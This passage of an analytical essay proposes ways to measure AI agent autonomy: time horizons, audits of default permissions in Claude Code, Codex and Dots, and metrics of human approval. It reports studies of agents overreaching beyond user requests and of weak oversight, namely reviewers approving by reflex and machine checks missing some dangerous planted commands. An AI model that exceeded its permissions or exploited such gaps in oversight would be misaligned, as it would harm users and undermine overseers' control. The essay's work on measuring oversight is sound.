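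The horizons also depend on the analysis behind them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the rate at which they double. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast capability is growing than of how long a given product could safely run alone.

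### The deployment overhang

Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise "deployment overhang". If the gap is real, exercised autonomy could rise a long way without a new model.

The steady growth of the longest turns supports the idea that models have unused capacity for autonomy, since people got longer runs out of models that were already available. Anthropic also found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This second finding is weaker evidence because the models also improved over those months, so users may have been keeping pace with better models and leaving no capacity unused.

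The comparison with METR's horizon supports an overhang only if an agent needs much longer than 42 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. An agent about seven times faster than a person would finish in 42 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code would already have matched the horizon. Only one turn in a thousand was that long, but most people do not have a five-hour task to hand over every time they open the tool. Most turns may be short only because most requests are small.

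A 50% horizon reflects a much lower success rate than most users would want before leaving an agent alone. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who cannot tell which group their task falls into have good reason to keep checking.

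Test results can overstate how well agents do real work. METR (2025) found that 38% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to real software issues passed the automated tests, but none of the 15 that METR staff reviewed by hand was ready to merge. That model is long out of date, but newer ones show a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research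 tasks without help.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the success rates that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the same model was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam considers the objection that some of the logged tasks were impossible for anyone. Such tasks would lower the success rate however good the model was, and an 80% threshold is especially sensitive to them.

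An overhang probably exists for well-specified tasks whose results a computer can check, where capability has moved well past a full working day. OpenAI describes its internal agents as able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while most Codex users outside the company do not yet run two agents at once. For work that calls for judgment, the overhang may be small or absent. Dividing a time horizon by a turn length does not give its size, and a developer that cites the overhang as a reason to loosen its defaults should have to show that it exists for the tasks its own users hand over.

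### The smallest set worth publishing

Six numbers per release would be enough to track run length. Four are the median and 99.9th percentile length of unattended runs, measured in minutes and in actions. The other two are the median and 99th percentile of total agent runtime, including subagents, per active user per day.

Tracking minutes per run, actions per run and total runtime together helps distinguish cases that are hard to tell apart by clock time alone. If minutes per run fall while actions per run hold steady, the model has become faster. If both rise, people are leaving the agent alone for longer stretches of work. If total runtime rises while the length of each run stays the same, people are running more agents or starting more tasks, and each agent probably gets less attention.

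As with the delegated share, the developer should report established and new users separately, because a surge of sign-ups can hide an increase in the longest run times, as may have happened in early 2026. It should also publish the same figures for scheduled and scripted runs. Anthropic's turn data cover only interactive sessions and OpenAI's runtime data leave out batch scripts, so both omit the runs least likely to have a person present.

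Developers can leave out peak concurrency, because a rise in parallel work will usually show up in runtime. Estimates of how long tasks would take a person are worth publishing occasionally, as a share of all requests, but they depend on a labeling model that the developer will keep replacing. Minutes and actions come directly from the harness's log, so the developer can repeat the measurement in a later release without relying on a model's judgment.

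## Auditing default permissions from version to version

An agent's default permissions partly determine how long it runs before a person steps in. An auditor with an account, a spare computer and a fixed set of test requests can check these defaults without seeing anyone's usage data.

### A procedure for each release

The audit covers eight classes of action, with one test request for each.

| Action class | Test request |
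|---|---|
| Read | Summarize a file in the project folder, then one outside it |
| Write | Add a line to a file in the project folder |
| Run commands | Run the project's test script |
| Reach the network | Download a public web page |
| Send messages | Email a one-line note to the auditor's second address |
| Spend money | Buy a named item that costs a dollar or two |
| Start other agents | Split a small job between two subagents |
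| Start on a schedule | Repeat a small job every hour |

Each request has one of four outcomes. The product *asks* a person, runs a *machine check*, *allows* the action with no check, or *refuses* it. The steps are the same for every release:

1. Set up a disposable computer or virtual machine with a folder of dummy files, a second email address and a payment card with a low limit.
2. Install the release, create a fresh account and leave every setting alone.
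3. Write down the version, date, plan, model, operating system and platform (terminal, code editor, desktop app or website).
4. Start a second session, make the eight requests in exactly the words used for the last release, and record each outcome. Repeat each request a few times, because the agent may choose a different tool on another attempt.
5. Save a dated copy of the product's documentation on permissions.
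6. Take an older account, with the settings and saved approvals of the previous release, upgrade it and make the same requests again.

The second session matters because the first may not show the usual default. Claude Code takes part of its configuration from feature flags, switches that Anthropic sets on its servers. According to a September 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the first session after an installation could start in Manual mode, where a person approves actions, because the flags had not yet arrived. The same happened in every session if the user had turned off flag fetching. An auditor who disconnected the test machine from Anthropic's servers as a precaution would therefore have recorded a more cautious default than ordinary users had.

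An action that passed an automated check looks the same on screen as one that was never checked. To tell them apart in Claude Code, the auditor can have the agent fetch a web page, then search the debug log for a request to the classifier that checks actions. If there is none, the `/status` command shows whether Anthropic's servers are set to do the checking instead. For products without such a log, the documentation may be the only evidence, and the audit should note which entries rely on it alone.

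Companies edit their pages in place, so the auditor has to save copies. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode is dated March 24, 2026, but the page now opens with an update from July 10 that a June copy lacks. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public, MIT-hosted catalog of agents, is a good example to follow. It gives an archived copy beside its links and marks an answer "unsure" where its compilers could not settle it.

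For Claude Code, the auditor should also save the output of `claude auto-mode defaults`, which prints the rules that the machine check applies. These rules can change while the recorded outcome stays "machine check". Anthropic added rules in at least five releases between versions 2.1.195 and 2.1.261. Since version 2.1.200, for example, the check has blocked the agent from disabling a test that guards security behavior, such as access control.

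The upgraded account shows how far a new default reaches existing users. Claude Code's VS Code extension can reopen in the mode the user last picked from its menu, and the desktop app remembers a choice for each folder. A new default may therefore apply to every new user but leave many existing users in their old mode.

### Claude Code before and after auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, and users had to switch it on themselves. It became generally available on July 10. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that version 2.1.207, released the same day, opened it to people who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Until then, users on those cloud services had to set a special variable.

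The default did not change until August 14, when new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began opening in auto mode. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the following week.

| Action class | Default until August 14 (Manual mode) | Default since August 14 (auto mode) |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Allow | Allow, though later versions ask before the first read outside the project folder |
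| Write in the project folder | Ask | Allow |
| Write to protected files, such as the agent's own settings | Ask | Machine check |
| Run commands | Ask, except for a set of read-only commands | Machine check, except for read-only commands |
| Reach the network | Ask | Machine check |
| Send messages or spend money through a connected service | Ask | Machine check, or ask if the organization requires it |
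| Start other agents | Needs testing | Machine check |
| Start on a schedule | Needs testing | Needs testing |

An auditor cannot fill every cell of the table from the documentation alone. According to its summary of Manual mode, only reads run without approval, but the prompts are described as covering edits, shell commands and network access. Starting a subagent is none of these, so the auditor would have to test whether it needs approval.

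The row for writing in the project folder is easy to miss. Anthropic's August post described auto mode as sending each tool call through a classifier, but according to the documentation, edits in the project folder skip it. For these edits, the default went from human approval to no check, although the user can still review the changes afterwards.

How the change reached people depended on their plan and their earlier choices.

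| Group | From August 14, 2026 | In the November 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users who had set no default | Moved to auto mode, with a notice | Auto mode |
| Users on those plans who had set another default | Asked once, and kept their setting if they declined | Asked once, and kept their setting if they declined |
| Teams whose administrator had set a default | Exempt | Exempt |
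| Enterprise, API and cloud-provider users | Exempt, but free to opt in | Moved to auto mode, from version 2.1.283 |
| Organizations set up for US health-privacy rules (HIPAA) | Not listed separately | Exempt |
| Scripts and programs that run Claude Code with nobody present | Exempt | Exempt |

When a script runs Claude Code in Manual mode, there is no one to ask, so the program refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Despite the exemption, according to Anthropic, these runs could start in auto mode before version 2.1.302 if they had not fetched the feature flags, for example because the user had turned off telemetry. That looks more like a side effect than a decision, and someone who audited only the interactive program would have missed it.

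Announcements are also unreliable for dating a change. On August 7, Anthropic planned to extend the new default to Enterprise, API and cloud users within about a month. The September copy of the documentation still lists Manual mode as their starting mode, and only the November copy lists auto mode. The August default also required at least version 2.1.228 on Mac and Linux and 2.1.233 on Windows, so anyone who had not updated kept the old behavior. Anthropic's *Changelog* gives a date for each version, which lets an auditor match a test machine's behavior to a date.

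At least one change tightened the defaults. In September, the machine check decided whether the agent could delete a critical folder such as the user's home directory. By November, Claude Code asked the person at the terminal instead, and refused the deletion if nobody answered within two minutes.

The default permission mode probably has a large effect on how long agents work alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. But the article appeared a week before the default changed, so the figure must come from people who had chosen auto mode or whose employers had. They probably had longer jobs to hand over than the average user, so the effect may be smaller for people whom Anthropic switched automatically.

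### Codex and Dots

OpenAI's Codex has three permission settings. The sandbox mode limits what the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces it. The approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask. According to OpenAI's documentation, a third setting names the reviewer, who is the user by default but can be a second agent.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes defaults that give the agent no network access and let it write only inside the active workspace. Within those limits, the Auto preset lets Codex read, edit and run commands in the working directory without asking, but it asks when it needs to go beyond them. Codex in the cloud also works offline by default after setup.

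Before August, Codex in this preset could run commands that Claude Code would have stopped to ask about, but those commands could access much less. Which product looked more autonomous therefore depended on whether an audit counted prompts or what each agent could access. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, but its auto mode does not require one and relies mainly on the classifier. An audit needs a note beside every "allow" and "machine check" that says what the action can access once it runs.

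OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option to have a second agent review Codex's requests to go outside its sandbox. The option changes only who decides on those requests and leaves the sandbox and its limits the same. The reviewing agent considers the user's intent, the likely impact and the security policy, and OpenAI says the feature expands what Codex can do without human intervention. For its own staff, OpenAI turns Auto-review on, requires the sandbox and keeps a list of permitted network destinations. Its employees and new customers therefore work under different defaults, and an audit should not treat a description of one group's defaults as evidence about the other's.

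Preset names, like announcements, can mislead auditors. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) maps Codex's older presets to current settings. The old "full-auto" preset corresponds to never asking for approval, while under the current option of the same name, the agent asks whenever it needs to leave the sandbox. An auditor who tracked only the label would miss this change.

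Consumer agents are harder to place in the grid. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* presents as always-on agents. Each has its own computer and works through the apps the user connects. *Getting started with your dot* says a dot can keep making progress between conversations, so starting work without a new request is part of the product rather than a feature users have to find. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

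For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase are among the actions that may need further review. The page doesn't specify which setting a new account starts with, so the auditor has to check. Some approval cards have an "Always allow" button, after which ChatGPT no longer asks before similar actions. A new account and one used for three months could therefore give very different audit results, even if neither user ever opened the settings.

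Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that US subscribers to the $20 Plus plan can now use Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT but still requires their approval. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent paused at login pages and, according to OpenAI, prompted the user to take over the browser. Signing in is not one of the eight classes, and it deserves its own row for consumer agents.

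Whether a customer has the agent at all is also a default, and it comes before any permission. Until November 18, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces had to enable Dots. Since then the agents have been on unless an administrator opts out, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirms that they are enabled by default. This change might leave every cell in the grid the same while giving thousands of employees an agent they did not have the week before.

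### Features that lengthen runs

A product can also run for longer without any change to its permission settings. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) lists several features that allow this. Claude Code has commands to pursue a goal, repeat a task in a loop, work in the background and run on a schedule. In Codex's Goal mode, the agent plans, acts, tests and reviews until it meets a stated condition. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes ChatGPT tasks that start on a schedule or when an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email.

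Smaller changes can also increase autonomy. Claude Code's optional "Proactive" style makes the model act more independently in a mode that still prompts for approval. The two-minute limit on requests to delete critical folders makes the permission stricter, because unanswered requests are now denied. But it also lengthens runs, because an agent that would once have waited all night for an answer now moves on to something else.

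Permissions can also depend on whether a session runs in the background. In auto mode, Claude Code asks before its first read outside the project folder, but in background sessions it reads without asking.

For each release, the auditor should therefore add three facts to the grid: every way the agent can start without a new human request, any limit on how long it can continue, and whether the product waits, refuses or goes ahead when nobody answers a prompt.

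### Scoring the code without running the agent

When an agent's orchestration code is public, an auditor can read many defaults directly from it. This code is the part of the harness that routes messages between models, tools and people. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They scored five attributes at three levels, mostly by looking for particular settings.

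| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can execute any code |
| Environment | Isolated container with limited access | Isolated container | Runs directly on the machine |
| Orchestration | At most one automatic reply or round | A limit above one | No limit set |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
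| Observability | Display or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The first two attributes concern the impact an agent can have, and the other three concern oversight. Three researchers scored ten applications, with an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human in the loop (0.65), the attributes most closely related to how long an agent runs unattended. It fell to 0.30 for actions, because developers can add tools that do not appear in the framework's settings.

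Eight of the ten applications could execute arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. Most had kept AutoGen's default settings, though one, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that a changed default in a popular framework would spread to many products whose developers never considered it.

An auditor can track drift by comparing the same settings in two releases, without paying for test runs. The three levels are too coarse for this. If a developer raised the limit on automatic replies from 2 to 2,000, orchestration would stay at the middle level, so the auditor should record the number itself.

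The method works only where the code is available and determines the defaults. OpenAI publishes the source of Codex's command-line program, so an auditor can follow its defaults from release to release. Dots run on OpenAI's own computers, where outsiders can't inspect them. Even a full copy of Claude Code's program would not have shown its starting mode in September, because that depended on flags from Anthropic's servers.

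Code also does not show how much a given approval requirement limits an agent's autonomy. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval, which the grid of action classes records.

### Why not a single score

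A single "permission score" per release could hide whether a product consults its user. Cihon and colleagues published no totals, but if an analyst gave one point for each "lower" in their results, two for each "middle" and three for each "higher", the application GPT-Academic would score 12 out of 15 and AutoTx would score 11. GPT-Academic always consults its user and AutoTx never does, but GPT-Academic scores higher because it can run any code, directly on the machine and with no limit on rounds.

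Adding up permission scores can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose refusing scores 0, asking 1, a machine check 2 and allowing 3. If a release starts asking about file edits it used to allow, and starts allowing purchases it used to ask about, the total stays the same, but the agent can now spend money without asking anyone. Weighting purchases more heavily would avoid this particular failure, but the trend would then depend on someone's choice of weights.

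Osmani makes a related objection to rating agents on a single scale. How far one agent may act alone and how many agents one person runs can change independently in a product.

The grid is short enough to publish. The auditor should also list every cell that has changed since the last release, with the version, the date, what the action can affect, and which groups of users were moved to the new default, asked about it or exempted. The list should start with actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, messages to other people and deletions. Only the developer can supply the number of sessions that start in each mode, which shows whether a change affects a few users or most of them.

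If readers need a headline, a short written summary works better than a number. For Claude Code in 2026, it could be, "Until August 14, the program asked new users for permission before it edited a file, ran most commands or accessed the network. Since then, on most individual and team plans, it has asked mainly when a safety check has blocked the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session."

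## Counting human confirmations and testing what they are worth

An audit of default permissions shows when a product is supposed to ask for approval, but not how often it asks, what people answer, or whether they look at the request before answering. Logs can show the first two, but testing the third usually takes an experiment.

### Four counts to keep apart

Control can pass between a person and a working agent in four ways, and each needs its own count.

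| Count | What happens | Why it can fall with no loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | The harness asks a person to approve one action | The user has permanently allowed a harmless command |
| Approvals given | The person says yes | People reject more of what they see |
| Interruptions | The person stops or redirects the agent | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Questions from the agent | The model stops by itself to ask something | Users give clearer instructions |

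Permission prompts and the agent's own questions look alike on screen but have different causes. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper about a tool that learns when a coding agent should consult its developer, counts only the agent's own requests as check-ins. It excludes Claude Code's permission prompts because the harness triggers them regardless of the developer's instructions.

Adding prompts and questions together can hide drift. Suppose an agent stops 44 times in a session, for 40 prompts and 4 questions. If the next model triggers 43 prompts and asks one question, the total is the same, but the model now decides three things that it used to ask the user about.

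The number of confirmations can also fall because people change how they supervise, for example by watching the agent and interrupting it when needed instead of approving each command.

The four counts leave out some supervision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. A log of prompts and interruptions would not record these later checks, though they can be careful.

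### What changes with experience

The best public data on these counts come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. As users gained experience, the share of sessions with full auto-approval rose from about 20% to over 40% by their 750th session. The share of turns they interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

The auto-approval figures do not show how much any one person changed. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have auto-approved more than others from the start. The default at the time also required manual approval, so some of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on their first day.

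Auto mode has since become the default, so later figures are not comparable with this series. A new user's sessions count as auto-approved unless the user changes the setting. The useful figure is now the share of users who switch to manual approval.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks, because it is measured per turn. If new users' turns averaged 10 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 20, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns respectively would equal 5 and 4.5 interruptions per 1,000 actions. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

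People interrupt agents for many reasons. When a Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, in 32% the person was supplying missing technical context or corrections. 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person had received enough help to carry on alone. Interrupting an agent because it is stuck does not show that the person was checking its judgment.

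Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

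The number of questions is still worth tracking because it depends heavily on the model. If a new model asks half as many questions on tasks of the same complexity, under the same settings, it is probably making more decisions by itself. The reasons for the questions matter too, since fewer requests for missing passwords would mean much less than fewer requests for approval.

Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell over time from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This does not contradict the rise in interruptions, which were counted per turn and compared between customers with different levels of experience. The staff's success rate on their hardest tasks also doubled, which suggests that the agent needed less help, but a Claude model judged whether each task had succeeded, and it could have missed defects that the employees also missed.

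### Why the involvement figures are upper bounds

Anthropic cannot count prompts or interruptions for agents that other companies build on its API, so it had a Claude model read individual tool calls with their context and judge whether a person was involved. The model found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

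These estimates are probably too high. In Anthropic's manual checks, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text written by a person who is not directing the agent. For instance, when an agent screens customer messages for abuse, the customer's words can look like a user's instructions.

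If the model wrongly detects a person in one of every five calls that have none, the measured share is *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*), where *t* is the true share. A measured 87% would then mean a true share of about 84%, and a measured 67% would mean about 59%. The error is larger when human involvement is lower, so any decline in involvement would look smaller than it is.

The figures are upper bounds only on human involvement visible in the context of a call. A company might have an employee review the agent's finished work in another system, where Anthropic cannot see it. The standard for involvement is also low, because a person who typed the original request and then left could count.

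### What the approval rate leaves out

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts cannot show whether users read them. If 3 in every 100 proposed commands deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses exactly those three and one who refuses three at random both approve 97%.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, so the share of prompts that people rejected has fallen from 7% to 3%. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The people who rejected the most prompts may also have moved to auto mode. The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

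Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic, so they do not simply agree to everything. Users can form an opinion of a plan because it describes what the agent intends to do, but a command can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Its review of 290 reports of agents mishandling files links 80 to auto-approval and 31 to uninformative prompts. The review covers only failures, so it does not show how often approval works.

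The comparison with plans has limits. Someone who rejects a plan may only want a different approach, so 39% is not the rate at which people catch mistakes.

Approval rates also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad. 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. An analyst who saw only that the number of prompts had fallen could not tell whether users had written broad rules like these or narrow ones, such as a rule that allows a single test script.

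### Planting a dangerous command

To test whether reviewers notice bad actions, an experimenter has to know which actions are bad. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic ensured this by replacing the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Overall, the testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's machine check blocked 937 of them (89%). The machine check's rate stayed flat as sessions went on, but the testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

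The machine check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the machine check allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943 (89.0% to 89.6%). For commands like these, adding an inattentive reviewer to a good automated check blocks almost no additional commands.

The test setting could have biased the results in either direction. Testers with no code of their own to lose were probably less careful than they would be at work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, some of the decline could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly may also get through more prompts.

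Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made the machine check the default. The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behavior, but points out that the machine check still let 11% of the commands through.

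The machine check did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Some of those actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different work or habits.

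### Letting users write the rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested other ways of asking for permission in a randomized experiment run outside the AI companies. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

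The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data).

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those helped by the model blocked 53.9%, and those with their own rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group helped by the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

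The rules did little because participants mostly declined to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and 15 had run automatically. They still reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did.

Yan later added some participants to the third group, without random assignment, to make up its numbers. The result was similar among the 94 people from the original randomized sample. The experiment lasted only about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Because the three designs differed in several ways at once, it does not show why people who had written "ask" rules approved more.

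Yan's participants were much better reviewers than Anthropic's testers, although their task was arguably subtler. They saw a plain-language description of each action, including the amount or recipient, and answered at most 18 prompts. The table shows the effect of such rates, assuming that 10 in every 1,000 proposed actions are bad. It gives the number of bad actions in every 1,000 that get through.

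| Reviewer | Bad actions approved | Ordinary actions approved | Bad actions per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 97% | 9.8 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 97% | 8.9 |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's machine check | 11% | 99.6% | 1.1 |

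The rows are not directly comparable. Anthropic did not publish how often its testers approved ordinary commands, so the table uses the 97% from real users. The machine check's 99.6% comes from an earlier test on Anthropic staff's own traffic. A dangerous shell command also differs from an unwanted lounge pass. The table still shows why counting approvals reveals so little. By the fiftieth prompt, an approval from Anthropic's testers provided almost no evidence that a command was safe.

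Asking less often might help, but there is little direct evidence on how much. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a simulation in which more prompts improved oversight up to a point and then made it worse, and proposes a study of real reviewers as the next step. In Yan's experiment, the model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without improving people's decisions, though 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in.

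### Configured and de facto autonomy

*Configured autonomy* is how independently a product's settings let the agent act. *De facto autonomy*, which is nearly the same as exercised autonomy, also depends on how carefully people review what the agent proposes.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, turn this distinction into a rule for classifying agents. At tier 2, the agent carries out a multi-step task and a person approves every material action. At tier 3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the approval log shows that people consistently approve actions by reflex, the paper classifies the agent at tier 3, even if its settings require approval. For example, a loan-processing agent that pauses for approval before each change to a customer's record would move up to tier 3 if the loan officer approved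 every change within a second.

Hsu and colleagues propose several kinds of evidence for telling whether a person considered a request before approving it. One is approval latency, the time between a prompt appearing and the person answering it. Very fast answers to long or unfamiliar requests suggest that nobody read the requests. But an experienced developer can recognize a routine test command in a second, and a twenty-minute delay may only mean that the person was at lunch. Latency is most informative for actions that are hard to undo, when compared with the latency of other requests of similar length.

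The edit rate is how often people change a proposed action before approving it. An edit is good evidence that someone read the proposal, since it is hard to correct something without looking at it. But many interfaces offer only "yes" or "no", so an edit rate of zero may mean that the interface doesn't allow edits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the agent framework LangChain as letting users approve, edit or reject, while other systems offer a yes-or-no choice, some with a "remember this" option.

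The rejection rate falls when reviewers stop paying attention, but also when the agent improves. It is useful mainly alongside an independent estimate of how many proposals should have been rejected.

Planted test items provide that estimate. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting proposals that are harmless but materially wrong, and blocking them before they take effect. For the loan agent, such a proposal could enter the wrong income in the right customer's record. The share that reviewers catch directly measures whether approval works.

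Review can fail even when all the other signals look healthy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed those that passed the automated checks, while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate perceived oversight (how attentive people feel), behavioral oversight (what they do) and effective oversight (whether what they do can reveal a problem). Latency and edits measure behavioral oversight, and planted items test effective oversight.

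Surveys mostly measure perceived oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Even practitioners who read every word may be unable to judge what they read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation erodes the skills reviewers need, so review could get worse even if latency stayed the same.

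Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds for using planted items to separate real review from reflexive approval. They also call for labor protections so that employers do not use the tests to punish staff. Reviewers who know about the tests may learn to spot planted items without getting better at spotting real mistakes. More broadly, experiments differ from practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

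### What to record besides the number of prompts

For each release, a developer should record the following, separately for new and established users and for each class of action:

- **Approval settings.** The share of sessions that start under each permission mode, whether the user chose that mode, and how many users have standing rules broad enough to allow any command.
- **Answers.** Approvals, rejections, edits and "always allow" clicks, counted separately for single actions and for plans.
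- **Time to answer.** The distribution for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, set against the length of the request.
- **Interruptions and questions.** Each per turn and per 100 actions, with the reason. Questions also need a breakdown by task complexity, so that a harder mix of work does not hide a model that asks less.
- **Machine checks.** How many actions the automated check blocked, and how often a person then overrode it.
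- **Review afterwards.** Whether anyone opened the changes or ran the result before using it. This is weak evidence of careful review, but it is the only trace of people who supervise at the end.
- **Catch rate.** The share of planted items that people stopped, by the number of prompts they had already seen, along with the share of ordinary actions they rejected. Without the second figure, someone who refuses everything would look like a perfect reviewer.

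The catch rate deserves priority because it is the only item on the list that shows whether people check actions before approving them. Measuring it does not take many tests. With 1,000 planted items per release, a developer could measure a catch rate of 15% to within about two percentage points, and with 100 items to within about seven. The items have to stay equally difficult from release to release, or the measured rate will change even when people's behavior has not. Users should know that tests occur, and the harness must block every planted action even when someone approves it.

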